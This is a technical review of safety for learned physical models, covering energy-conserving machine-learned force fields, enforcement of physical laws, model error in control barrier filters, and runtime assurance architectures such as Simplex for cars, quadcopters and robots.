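In *From Evaluation to Design*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained one network design with three ways of producing forces. They simulated seven molecules outside the training data for 100,000 steps each and measured how far the total energy drifted. The errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), and an atom at room temperature has about 39 meV of kinetic energy.

| Source of the forces | Force error (meV/Å) | Energy drift (meV per atom) |
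|---|---|---|
| Predicted directly | 4.22 | 260,000 |
| Gradient of an energy with jumps | 3.01 | 19.1 |
| Gradient of a smooth energy | 3.02 | 0.68 |

The direct forces were only 40% less accurate than those in the last row, but the drift was almost 400,000 times larger.

The network in the middle row considers a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours. When one atom replaces another on the list, the predicted energy jumps, and the gradient does not include the jump. The version in the last row fades neighbours in and out instead. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) adds that the simulation needs a suitable time step and integration method.

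Drift depends on a model's training as well as its design. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) reports that an under-trained copy of a model drifted over 100 times more than the fully trained one, and that training mattered more than the form of the cutoff that limits which neighbours count. This need not contradict the middle row, where the problem was an abrupt jump, but it means that comparing drift between models with different amounts of training is a poor way to judge which design is better.

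*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) shows that even a small departure from energy conservation can heat a simulation rapidly. It scores force models from 0, for forces that conserve energy, to 1, for forces with no conservative part. The paper's direct-force model of water scored 0.004, yet it heated the simulated water by about 7 degrees per picosecond. A general-purpose model called ORB, which had not been trained on the same dataset, heated it ten times faster.

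#### Stability under a thermostat

Many simulations include a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature steady. It can remove the false heat, but Bigi and colleagues found that a strong thermostat acting on each atom separately, while bringing the water to the right temperature, slowed its diffusion about fivefold. A simulation would therefore need to run much longer to cover the same behaviour.

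A thermostat that acted on all the atoms together disturbed the motion less. It kept the average temperature within 1 degree of the target for both models. With ORB, however, the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold, which an engineer monitoring only the average would have missed.

#### Speed and accuracy

The main argument for direct forces is speed. According to Bigi and colleagues, differentiating the energy typically makes a network two to three times slower to run and three times slower to train. They recover most of that time by training one network to predict both kinds of force. The simulation uses direct forces at every step and applies a correction from energy-derived forces at every eighth step. In their tests, the results were practically indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the simulation took about 20%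 longer than with direct forces alone.

*Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) reports a different way to save time, which preserves energy conservation. Lysogorskiy and colleagues describe a single family of energy models whose compute requirements vary more than 100-fold with the accuracy the user needs, so a factor of two or three seems less decisive.

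Evidence on whether direct or energy-derived forces are more accurate is mixed. Direct forces had about 30% more error in the water tests, but *ADAPT* (2025), whose network predicts forces directly, cites cases in which direct forces are more accurate. It also reports that its network beat a leading energy-based model at relaxation, the search for an arrangement of atoms with minimal energy. Relaxation is more forgiving than a long simulation because it ends once the atoms settle. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) finds that direct-force models often do worse in applications than energy-based models, even when their test accuracy is equal or better. Like Bigi and colleagues, it recommends using direct-force models for pre-training or alongside energy-based models.

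Ordinary error scores can miss a mismatch between a model's forces and its energy. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) constructs two models of a pair of atoms with identical forces, and therefore identical force errors. In the first, the forces match the slope of the model's energy. The second has a perfect energy curve, but its forces do not match the slope of that curve. *MLIP Arena* (2025), a public benchmark, uses a similar comparison to measure this mismatch in other models. Both checks move two atoms along a line, where any smooth force is the gradient of some energy. They can therefore detect a mismatch between a model's energy and its forces, but not the energy that a larger molecule might gain by moving around a closed path.

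For long simulations the evidence clearly favours energy-derived forces, at least as a regular correction.

### Penalties or hard enforcement

Researchers disagree about whether a network needs explicit physics. In January 2026, Afonso and colleagues reported that the predictions of a network trained without the physical laws satisfied those laws more closely than the predictions of one trained with penalties for violating them. Both networks predicted the densities of 17 kinds of particle in a plasma (an electrically charged gas) from the pressure, the current and the container's radius.

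Their method, a denoising model, adds random noise to correct densities and trains a network $g$ to restore them. In operation, it starts from random values and repeats

$$y \leftarrow y + \eta\,\big(g(y, x) - y\big),$$

which moves the estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the restored version each time. It usually settles within 50 to 100 repetitions. Afonso and colleagues measured violations of three laws: conservation of current, the ideal gas law, and quasi-neutrality, the near-equality of positive and negative charge. The figures are approximate and in standardised units.

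| Model | Prediction error | Violation of the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with penalties | 0.045 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Trained with penalties, then corrected exactly | 0.045 | 0 |
| Denoising model | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The denoising model halved the penalised network's violations, but the exact correction eliminated them. The denoising model's advantage over the penalised network may come simply from better accuracy. The simulated training data satisfy the laws, so predictions closer to the data will usually violate them less. The experiment did not include an equally accurate ordinary network for comparison, so it cannot show that denoising taught the model the laws themselves. It also used only one dataset of 3,000 simulated cases, and the test cases were drawn at random from that set.

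In *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems* (June 2026), Roohi argues that researchers should stop using soft penalties as their main way to achieve physical consistency, because a penalty guarantees nothing outside the training data and training can violate a physical law to fit the data better. He concedes that building the law into a network takes more engineering effort and restricts the functions the network can represent. The article is an opinion piece about one field, and Roohi asks readers to treat the recent preprints it cites, some of them his own, as provisional.

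The two papers agree that penalties work poorly but differ on what should replace them. Roohi wants authors to label each physical property as hard, soft or audited, where audited means that they only measured violations afterwards. The denoising model would be labeled audited for all three laws. An audit may be enough for a scientist who wants fast, accurate estimates under familiar conditions. It is not enough for a safety proof that relies on conservation of current, because a small average violation on test data does not bound the violation in a new case.

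Hard enforcement can take less computation than a penalty. Bigi and colleagues considered a penalty that would push directly predicted forces towards conserving energy, and found that calculating it exactly needs $3N$ evaluations for $N$ atoms, or 300 for a molecule of 100 atoms. Deriving the forces from an energy takes two or three times as much computation as one evaluation and needs no penalty.

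Roohi still considers penalties defensible for inverse problems, such as reconstructing a flow from scattered measurements. Penalties also suit laws that are only roughly true, because strong data can then override the law. But for an exact law with a formula that is practical to compute, Roohi's argument against penalties is stronger.

### What an enforced law does not secure

A model can satisfy an enforced law exactly and still have the wrong parameters. The oscillator in the previous section that ran 5% too fast is an example. A network that learned the spring's energy with a stiffness about 10% too high would make the same error, because the frequency is proportional to the square root of the stiffness.

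Larger models can have the same timing error because matching the force at one arrangement of atoms fixes only the slope of the energy there, not its curvature, which sets how fast the atoms vibrate. *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* (2026) examines models that match the true force at a given arrangement but have the wrong curvature.

A simulation can conserve energy and still enter unrealistic states. Liu, Qu and colleagues also ran their network at 2,000 kelvin, hot enough to break bonds. The version whose energy had drifted by only 0.68 meV per atom produced sudden temperature jumps. The largest jump in each run averaged 9,734 degrees within 10 femtoseconds. A version with extra smoothing reduced that average to 490 degrees, although the improvement was much smaller at higher temperatures.

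More training data may not help if it all comes from the same region. In *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (2026), learned models of a crystal predicted forces accurately on test data, but in the simulations with $N = 128$ all four trajectories eventually left the crystal's stable region. Enlarging the training set made little difference. Adding an energy term that rises outside the region covered by the data helped substantially, though one version still allowed noticeable displacement.

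The port-Hamiltonian network has a similar gap. Drgoňa and colleagues note that the architecture does not by itself make the plant's resting point stable. A model of a hanging pendulum could satisfy the energy rule exactly and still come to rest at the wrong angle. If engineers know the correct resting point, they can add it to the loss, but this reintroduces a soft penalty for a property that the architecture does not guarantee.

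Some physical laws are approximations. The standard equations of fluid flow treat a gas as continuous, which works when the distance molecules travel between collisions is tiny compared with the device. Roohi gives the example of a micro-nozzle, where the gas is nearly continuous at the throat but so thin in the plume that molecules rarely collide. A network built to satisfy the standard equations everywhere would be wrong in the plume, and checking its residual would not reveal the error because the residual would still be zero.

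## How model error weakens a safety guarantee

A proof about a model applies to the plant only if it accounts for a known bound on the difference between the two. An error in a single parameter, such as a car's maximum braking, can make a safety filter fail.

### An error in the brakes

Suppose a filter assumes that the brakes can deliver 8 m/s². If it intervenes as late as this model allows, it first applies full braking at 25 metres from an obstacle when the car travels at 20 m/s. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at

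$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 25} \approx 12 \text{ m/s}.$$

A filter that starts braking earlier may still fail. The barrier filter with $\alpha = 1$ starts to brake at 45 metres, which would leave enough room if it braked fully from there. But it increases the braking command gradually, and when it first commands more than 5 m/s², the car is 23 metres away and travelling at 16 m/s. The car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the filter starts at 65 metres and never commands more than 4.7 m/s², so the car avoids the obstacle. The filter does not guarantee this outcome, because from 30 m/s the same setting ends in a collision at about 4 m/s.

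The reliable fix is to have the filter assume the lowest plausible braking deceleration. If that is 5 m/s², the last safe braking point for a car travelling at 20 m/s moves to 40 metres. On a dry road, the car must then brake 15 metres earlier than necessary, but engineers can recover some of that distance by learning more about the brakes.

| What engineers know about the maximum braking | Last safe braking point from 20 m/s |
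|---|---|
| At least 5 m/s² | 40 metres |
| At least 6 m/s² | 33.3 metres |
| At least 7 m/s² | 28.6 metres |
| Exactly 8 m/s² | 25 metres |

Underestimating the brakes wastes road, whereas overestimating them causes a crash. The proof therefore needs a bound on the error in one direction only. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, state this as a general condition. Let $H(u)$ be the amount by which a command $u$ satisfies the barrier condition, so that the command passes if $H(u) \ge 0$. If

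$$H_{\text{model}}(u) \le H_{\text{true}}(u) \quad \text{for every permitted command } u,$$

then any command that passes in the model also passes on the plant. The model may be badly wrong, as long as it is never more optimistic than the plant about this constraint.

### Worst-case disturbance sets

The most direct way to get a bound is to list everything that could disturb the plant, give each disturbance a range, and require the barrier condition to hold for the worst combination. For the car, suppose that $b$ is 8 m/s² and that a downhill slope can take away up to 1 m/s². The filter must then demand

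$$u \ge b\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right) + 1.$$

This margin is not enough by itself, because at $h = 0$ it requires 9 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver. The designers also have to shrink the safe set by calculating $h$ with the 7 m/s² they can count on. This interaction between the margin and actuator limits is one reason robust barrier functions are harder to construct than ordinary ones.

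Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safety on the Fly*, avoid the construction by simulating an emergency manoeuvre at every control step. Their filter repeats the simulation under many sampled disturbances and uses the worst result as its barrier value. They assume, partly as a guess, that the worst disturbances lie at the ends of their ranges, and they acknowledge that a finite sample does not guarantee safety against every disturbance in the set. In simulated driving with a one-fifth-scale car, the crash rate was 0.80 without a filter, 0.12 with a version that ignored disturbances and 0.09 with the robust version.

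The guarantee also assumes that the ranges are wide enough, and engineers often estimate them from recorded data. Very wide ranges, however, can make a controller too cautious. In the thesis *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, Cosner (2025) develops methods that keep their guarantees under bounded errors, but finds that these methods often make robots so conservative that performance suffers. AL-Sunni and colleagues report an extreme case from a simulation of a quadcopter descending between obstacles in changing wind. With the worst-case filter, the quadcopter stayed safe in all 26 runs, but only because it climbed out of the test area within 0.35 seconds and did not come back, so it never reached the goal.

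Their own filter narrows the bound during flight. It holds a bank of 11,341 candidate models with different winds, drag and payloads, and checks how well each would have predicted the last tenth of a second. It keeps every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest, and the command must satisfy the barrier condition for all of them. This filter was safe and reached the goal in all 26 runs, while three other adaptive filters did so in 16 to 23. Part of the advantage may come from the bank, which included the unknown payload, whereas the other filters modelled only an unknown force.

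With a larger tolerance, the filter keeps more models and stays farther from obstacles. The median closest approach rose from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres between the smallest and largest tolerances tested. The proof requires a tolerance large enough to retain a sufficiently cautious model, but the filter cannot calculate that value in flight, so AL-Sunni and colleagues chose it by experiment.

Recent data also contain no information about conditions in which the plant has not operated. While a car coasts, its motion is the same whether its brakes can deliver 5 m/s² or 8 m/s². Every candidate braking limit fits the data equally well, so a conservative filter has to allow for all of them and brake at 40 metres.

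### Gaussian processes and ensembles

Other methods estimate how uncertain a learned model is at each state. A Gaussian process, one of the data-driven models that Wabersich and colleagues recommend for safety filters, returns a prediction $\mu(x)$ together with a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that grows with distance from the data. Under certain assumptions, the true function satisfies

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

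with a stated probability, where $\beta$ depends on that probability. Suppose that $\beta$ is 3 and the model predicts a maximum braking of 8 m/s². On a surface with plenty of data, $\sigma$ might be 0.3, so the filter can rely on 7.1 m/s² and wait until 28 metres. On a surface with little data, $\sigma$ might be 1, which brings the filter back to 5 m/s² and 40 metres. The main assumption is that the true function is about as smooth as the engineers supposed when they set up the model. If grip drops abruptly at a patch of ice, the bound can fail there.

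Gaussian processes scale poorly to large datasets, so researchers often use an ensemble of neural networks instead. As Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues explain in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), each network trains on a different resampling of the same data and predicts both the next state and its random variation. The networks should agree where data are plentiful and tend to disagree where data are scarce, so the size of the disagreement serves as an estimate of the model's error.

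This estimate is not a bound, because disagreement between networks can reveal a shortage of data but not an error that all of them share. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the networks are flexible enough to represent the plant and that their predictions are unbiased where the training data is dense. An ensemble trained on dry roads, with no input for wetness, could agree almost perfectly on 8 m/s² and be wrong on every wet road.

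### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives a bound from a predictor's past errors, whatever caused them. Suppose engineers record the error in the predicted stopping distance for 99 stops and take the 95th smallest as their bound. The error in the next stop then has at least a 95% chance of staying within the bound. This requires the 100 stops to be exchangeable, which means that they were equally likely to occur in any order. A stop on a wet road after 99 on dry roads breaks this assumption. A control loop also breaks it, because each state depends on the one before.

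*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a version of conformal prediction that does not need exchangeability. Its filter uses a learned reachability value function to predict how safe the plant will be after the requested command. One step later, the filter compares that prediction with a value calculated from the new state and records how much the prediction overestimated safety. It subtracts a margin based on these past errors from its next prediction, and switches to a learned safe controller if the result is too low.

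The margin depends on a number $\alpha_t$ (unrelated to the barrier constant), and a smaller $\alpha_t$ gives a larger margin. After each step,

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin and 0 otherwise. In one experiment the target $\alpha$ was 0.2 and the learning rate $\lambda$ was 0.05. Each miss then lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel when one prediction in five misses. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, the share of misses after $T$ steps differs from 20% by at most $17/T$, or 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps.

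The theorem therefore bounds the long-run error rate but not each violation. It allows about 200 misses in 1,000 steps, and these may be large or consecutive. Many will be harmless, because the plant may be far from any limit. But a limit such as "no contact" needs a stronger guarantee, and Huriot and colleagues rightly call theirs soft. The theorem also defines errors relative to the learned value function, which may be wrong about what is dangerous. It does not certify the safe controller either.

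In simulation, the method clearly outperformed a fixed threshold. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps in which a car had to reach goals among obstacles using camera images.

| Controller | Steps that the value function rated unsafe | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 36 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 20 | 0.8 |

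Both kinds of filter kept the car from reaching most of its goals, and to a similar extent, but with the adaptive filter the car was in states rated unsafe for far fewer steps.

### Model exploitation

Optimisation makes model error worse because the planner tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that would work equally well on the real plant. The model is as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it, and the errors in its scores are independent and random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan with the highest score is overrated by about 2.5 points on average, or about 3.2 points if the planner compares 1,000 plans.

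Training a controller inside a learned model is a much larger search of this kind. If the model overestimates the brakes at speeds that the recordings rarely cover, a controller rewarded for short journeys can learn to drive at those speeds and brake late. *RENEW* (2026) calls this model exploitation and considers it the central vulnerability of reinforcement learning with learned models. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says the problem arises partly because engineers train the model to minimise prediction error but the controller to maximise reward, and warns that it can lead to catastrophic failure.

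*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two controllers, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that $\pi$ performs better on the real plant but $\pi'$ performs better in the model. The paper proves that if designers may choose from a sufficiently rich set of controllers, every model is exploitable unless its ranking of them matches their real ranking exactly or one of the two rankings is trivial, meaning that every controller scores the same. The proof establishes that such a pair exists, but it does not imply that training will find one or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the loss stays below a chosen tolerance.

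Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans a short way ahead and replans at every step, found little difference between predicted and actual rewards on a simulated two-link pendulum. It attributes this to the short horizon and possibly the replanning. But the car cannot use a very short horizon, because its plan has to include the whole stop.

The alternative is to confine the controller to regions where the model is accurate. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called Dyna-SAuR. It starts from some recorded data and a definition of failure, and then repeats four steps:

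1. It trains an ensemble on the data collected so far.
2. Inside the ensemble, it trains a safety filter that treats entering an uncertain region as a failure, just like falling over.
3. It trains the controller behind this filter, partly in the model and partly on the plant.
4. It adds the new data, which enlarges the region where the model is certain and makes the next filter less restrictive.

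Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal and a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Over ten training runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with. On the cart, it failed at most once. A method with the same kind of model but no safety filter earned higher rewards on both tasks, and on the walker the region where the model was certain grew only modestly, so avoiding uncertainty reduces performance.

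The reduction is large enough to matter for training on a real machine, where each failure may break something. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a guarantee, because the filter comes from sampled simulations and relies on the ensemble to detect its own errors. They also describe a real one-wheeled robot that used the same treatment of uncertainty to learn to race from 11 minutes of driving. It beat a conventional controller, but the result concerns performance rather than safety.

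### From simulation to hardware

Researchers choose the model error in a simulation, but they have to discover it on a real machine, where the simplified model that the filter uses is often a large source of it.

In *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, Compton, Cohen and Ames (2025) examine filters that, like the robot dog's, plan with a simplified model. The safety proof fails if the controller tracking the filter's commands responds more slowly than the filter lets the machine approach a limit. Their predictive barrier function simulates the full machine a short time ahead and uses the result to set a margin, which it adds to the barrier condition. Because these simulations take time, Compton and colleagues also trained a network to supply the margin, using many parallel simulations with varied physical parameters.

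The filters were tested on ARCHER, a hopping robot balanced by three flywheels, as it moved among obstacles. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, the ordinary filter was unsafe, while both the calculated and the learned margins kept the robot safe for the whole trial. This is useful evidence that the margin addresses a real problem, but one trial is not enough to estimate how often the margin would fail. The theorem covers the detailed simulation, so its relevance to the robot depends on how closely the simulation matches the robot.

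Two groups each flew a Crazyflie, a small quadcopter, past an obstacle. Knoedler and colleagues modeled it as a simple mass whose acceleration the filter sets, and treated everything this model leaves out as a disturbance. On six random flight paths, the quadcopter always collided under the filter without a disturbance margin and never under the robust filter. The first filter also avoided the obstacle once they tuned $\alpha$ to be small enough, as in the car example, whereas the robust filter was safe at every value they tried.

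AL-Sunni and colleagues used a fan to push the quadcopter towards the obstacle. With a fixed model, the filter broke the safety limit in six of eight flights, whereas the adaptive filter kept to it in all eight. That difference is very unlikely to be chance. The adaptive filter also coped when they hung a swinging weight from the quadcopter and cut the rope in flight. But eight flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, and six such flights with a rate of up to 39%. In these flights, the adaptive filter used only the best-fitting model, with no tolerance, so nothing ensured that the model was as cautious as the proof requires.

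Tests on a small racing car suggest that a cautious model error can still cause a crash. The car's controller planned its path under a barrier constraint. With a fixed tyre model, the car crashed on both slippery plastic tyres and rubber ones. AL-Sunni and colleagues attribute the crashes to an overly conservative model, which made the car stray far from its intended path. With the adaptive model, it completed six laps on plastic and five on rubber. As with the lorry behind the braking car, an error that is cautious for one limit can be unsafe for another, so engineers have to check whether it is cautious for each constraint.

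### Errors in perception and state estimation

A car with a perfect model of its brakes can still stop too late if it is wrong about where it is. Cosner points out that barrier-function proofs usually assume perfect knowledge of both the state and the dynamics, and warns that this can produce false confidence. Wabersich and colleagues openly assume direct measurements of the state in their comparison of filters.

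Designers can treat a bounded measurement error like a bounded model error. Suppose the distance reading can be 1 metre too long, the speed reading 0.5 m/s too low, and both readings a tenth of a second old. With brakes that deliver 8 m/s² and a measured speed of 20 m/s, the car may really be travelling at 20.5 m/s and need 26.3 metres to stop. Adding 1 metre for the distance error and 2 metres for the delay moves the last safe braking point from 25 metres to 29.3. With brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the same errors move it from 40 metres to 45.1. The increase is larger on the poor road because extra speed adds more stopping distance when braking is weaker.

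Such a bound is much harder to find for a neural network that estimates distance from camera images. A laser rangefinder may be wrong by a few centimetres, but a network can miss a pedestrian altogether. The filter then has no obstacle to calculate a distance to, so adding a margin to the distance doesn't help. A conformal bound could cover, say, 95% of images like those in the calibration set, but successive images are closely related, so the failures may all fall within the same two seconds.

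Cosner's thesis describes the available compromises. Robust methods keep a strict guarantee when measurement errors are bounded, but they reduce performance. Learning can reduce the uncertainty, but may lose the formal guarantee. Probabilistic methods handle unbounded disturbances, but guarantee only that the risk is bounded.

Filters that work directly from images compress each image into a short list of numbers and judge safety from that list. Huriot and colleagues note that the same list can correspond to several real situations, and that the learned safety value may not reflect the most dangerous of them. For example, a parked van may look the same whether or not a pedestrian is hidden behind it.

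The quadcopter experiments provide little evidence on this problem. AL-Sunni and colleagues tracked their aircraft's position with external motion-capture cameras, and Knoedler and colleagues leave onboard perception to future work. Because an adaptive filter selects its model by comparing predictions with measurements, a faulty sensor may even cause it to select the wrong one. The filter can treat a drifting position reading as wind and correct for a gust that does not exist.

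## What a system does when a limit is threatened or broken

Margins for model and sensor error make a violation less likely, but engineers still have to decide what the system does when the plant gets close to a limit or crosses it. There are five main responses, and each takes more control away from the learned component than the one before.

| Response | What it needs to know | How fast it must act |
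|---|---|---|
| Clip the command | The actuator's range | Within the same control step |
| Modify the command | The state, a model of the plant and a safe set | Within the same control step |
| Reject the command | A test for the command and a safe substitute | Before the command reaches the actuator |
| Switch to a fallback controller | The states from which the fallback can still succeed | Before the plant leaves those states |
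| Shut down through an interlock | One or two direct measurements and a trip value | Before the plant gets from the trip value to damage |

Clipping ignores the plant's state, so it can enforce an actuator's range but not a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two forms. Hard clipping changes a command only if it is out of range. Smooth clipping applies a curve such as $\tanh(u)$, which is differentiable everywhere but also changes commands that are within range. For example, with a range of −1 to 1, $\tanh$ changes a command of 0.5 to 0.46.

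The safety filters described earlier modify commands. Rejection suits commands that a filter cannot sensibly adjust by small amounts, such as an instruction to enter a closed road. In *GURU* (2026), Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues describe a system built by their company, MSBAI, in which a rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits before it reaches an actuator. A good score on other criteria cannot offset a broken limit. But the plant keeps moving after a rejection, as a car travelling at 20 m/s does when its bad steering command is rejected, so the system also needs to issue a substitute command.

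An interlock is a separate device that stops the plant without involving the controller. Suppose the pressure in a cooling compressor can rise by 0.5 bar per second, and the interlock takes two seconds to sense that the pressure has reached the trip value and stop the motor. If the trip value is 20 bar, the pressure can reach 21 bar, so the equipment must withstand at least 21 bar. The interlock should have its own sensor, logic and power supply, because a fault in a shared part could disable both it and the controller. Grosvenor and colleagues note that the main common-cause concern with digital controls in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. Shutdown cannot protect an aircraft in flight, because the aircraft cannot safely stop.

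### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the standard way to use a fallback controller in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) sums up this design, the Simplex architecture, as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system retains the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It is the best-known form of runtime assurance, the practice of monitoring an unverified controller in operation and overriding it when necessary. At each control step it works as follows:

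1. The unverified controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the plant safe after that command.
3. If it could, the switching rule passes the command to the plant. Otherwise, it gives control to the fallback.
4. The fallback, which engineers have verified in advance, brings the plant to a safe condition or holds it there.
5. Control returns to the unverified controller once the plant is far enough inside the safe region.

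*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor can let the learner make mistakes as long as their own brakes would still prevent a crash.

The proof covers the monitor and the fallback, so the network can be as complex as its developers like. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they change the main controller, which may even be a person. In 2016, for example, an automatic system pulled an F-16 out of a dive after its pilot lost consciousness. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that runtime assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller.

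According to Foo's slides on Sha's paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the key to reliability is a simple, dependable core rather than how diverse the components are. This fits Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. It is also compatible with the advice on nuclear plants, because a mechanical pressure switch is both simpler than the controller and different from it.

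### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback, starting there, keeps the plant in recoverable states from then on. A common rule shrinks the set of recoverable states by the most the state can change in one control step, and switches to the fallback when the plant leaves the smaller set.

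Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that deliver 8 m/s², and a monitor checks every tenth of a second whether to switch from the learned controller to a fallback that brakes fully. The fallback needs 25 metres to stop the car. If the learned controller can accelerate at 3 m/s², then in the worst case the car covers 2.0 metres before the next check and its stopping distance grows by 0.8 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch when the obstacle is 27.8 metres away. If the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, it has to switch at 31.8 metres. If it waits until 22 metres, the car hits the obstacle at almost 7 m/s, even if the fallback works perfectly and the brakes respond instantly.

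Most machines have no such simple formula. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares ways to obtain a switching rule. Algebraic conditions derived in advance need very little computation during operation, but they depend on the accuracy of the underlying safety certificate and can be very cautious. Other methods prove safety while the system runs. The driving study with the instructor analogy computes every position the car could reach and switches if this region overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

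Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop the requirement to verify the fallback in advance. Checks during operation replace that verification, so the fallback can itself be a neural network. In a case study on groups of F-16 aircraft, they prove that the system prevents collisions even though its controllers occasionally output unsafe commands. The drawback of such methods is that the check must finish within the control step.

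### Monitor failures, false alarms and repeated switching

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the original Simplex design protects the plant only against faults in the complex controller, so the monitor and the fallback must execute correctly. If all three run on one computer and the learned controller's software crashes it, the monitor and the fallback stop too. Engineers can run the monitor on separate hardware and set the interlock to trip if the monitor's regular signal stops.

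A stricter monitor is not automatically safer, because monitors can also react to dangers that do not exist. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm probability of one in 100,000 per check causes one false alarm every 2.8 hours on average. If real danger arises once in 1,000 hours, there are 360 false alarms for each real danger. In a car, each false alarm could trigger emergency braking in front of a lorry.

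Repeated switching is a third problem. The comparison of switching rules lists the chattering of safety filters among the reasons to choose Simplex, but Simplex can also chatter if its return rule is poorly chosen. Suppose the monitor switches at 27.7 metres and returns control as soon as its test passes again. After one step of full braking, the car is travelling at 19.2 m/s and needs a margin of 2.66 metres beyond its stopping distance. It has 2.70 metres, so the learned controller takes over. If the car then accelerates, the margin falls to 4 centimetres within a tenth of a second, and the fallback brakes hard again.

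Designers can prevent this by requiring a larger margin to return from the fallback than to switch to it, or by setting a minimum time under the fallback. But if they require 5 metres to return, the car never reaches that margin, because full braking keeps the margin constant. The car stops and stays there until the obstacle moves or a person takes over, much like the robots that deadlocked under a safety filter.

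### Safe driving on a failed mission

A monitor protects only the constraints its designers gave it. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested what happens when a car drives safely but its high-level commands are wrong. In a highway simulator, a planner had to take the car through checkpoints to a goal, avoid restricted zones and stay within a fuel budget. They injected faults that made the car skip checkpoints, enter restricted zones or waste fuel, and tested each method in 108 runs.

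| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Average fallback actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Vehicle-level Simplex | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Vehicle and mission rules, several steps ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The zeros for the vehicle-level monitor are unsurprising, since nobody had given it the mission rules. The monitor in the third row detected 41% of the faults but saved no more missions than having no monitor, because it often acted after the mission was already in trouble. Looking ahead one or two steps raised success only to 52% or 54%, whereas looking ahead four steps raised it to 72%. As with the braking car, detection helps only if the fallback has enough time to work.

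The fallback was also weak, because it could keep the car in its lane and slow it down but could not plan a new route. In all 30 runs that failed under the best monitor, the fallback acted but was not enough, and 24 of those runs included a vehicle safety failure. Detection was late or missing in nine.

In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, a trained neural network issued the commands. The network completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with vehicle-level checks and 75% with mission checks. In runs without faults, the mission monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. There were few of these runs, judging by the reported success rates, which are all multiples of one-sixth. The results are good evidence that vehicle-level checks do not protect a mission, but the success rates apply only to one simulator and one set of invented faults.

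### When no command satisfies every constraint

The car travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres from an obstacle, needed to brake at 10 m/s² to stop in time, but its brakes could deliver only 8 m/s². The controller still has to output a command, and a solver that only reports "infeasible" doesn't provide one.

One approach is to rank the constraints and give up the least important first. Suppose the designers' first priority is that the car not touch the obstacle, and their second is that it stop two metres short. At 26 metres from the obstacle, the car can no longer stop two metres short, but full braking still stops it with one metre to spare. Under a strict ranking, the controller solves a series of optimisation problems. It first minimises the violation of the top constraint, then holds that result fixed while it minimises the violation of the next.

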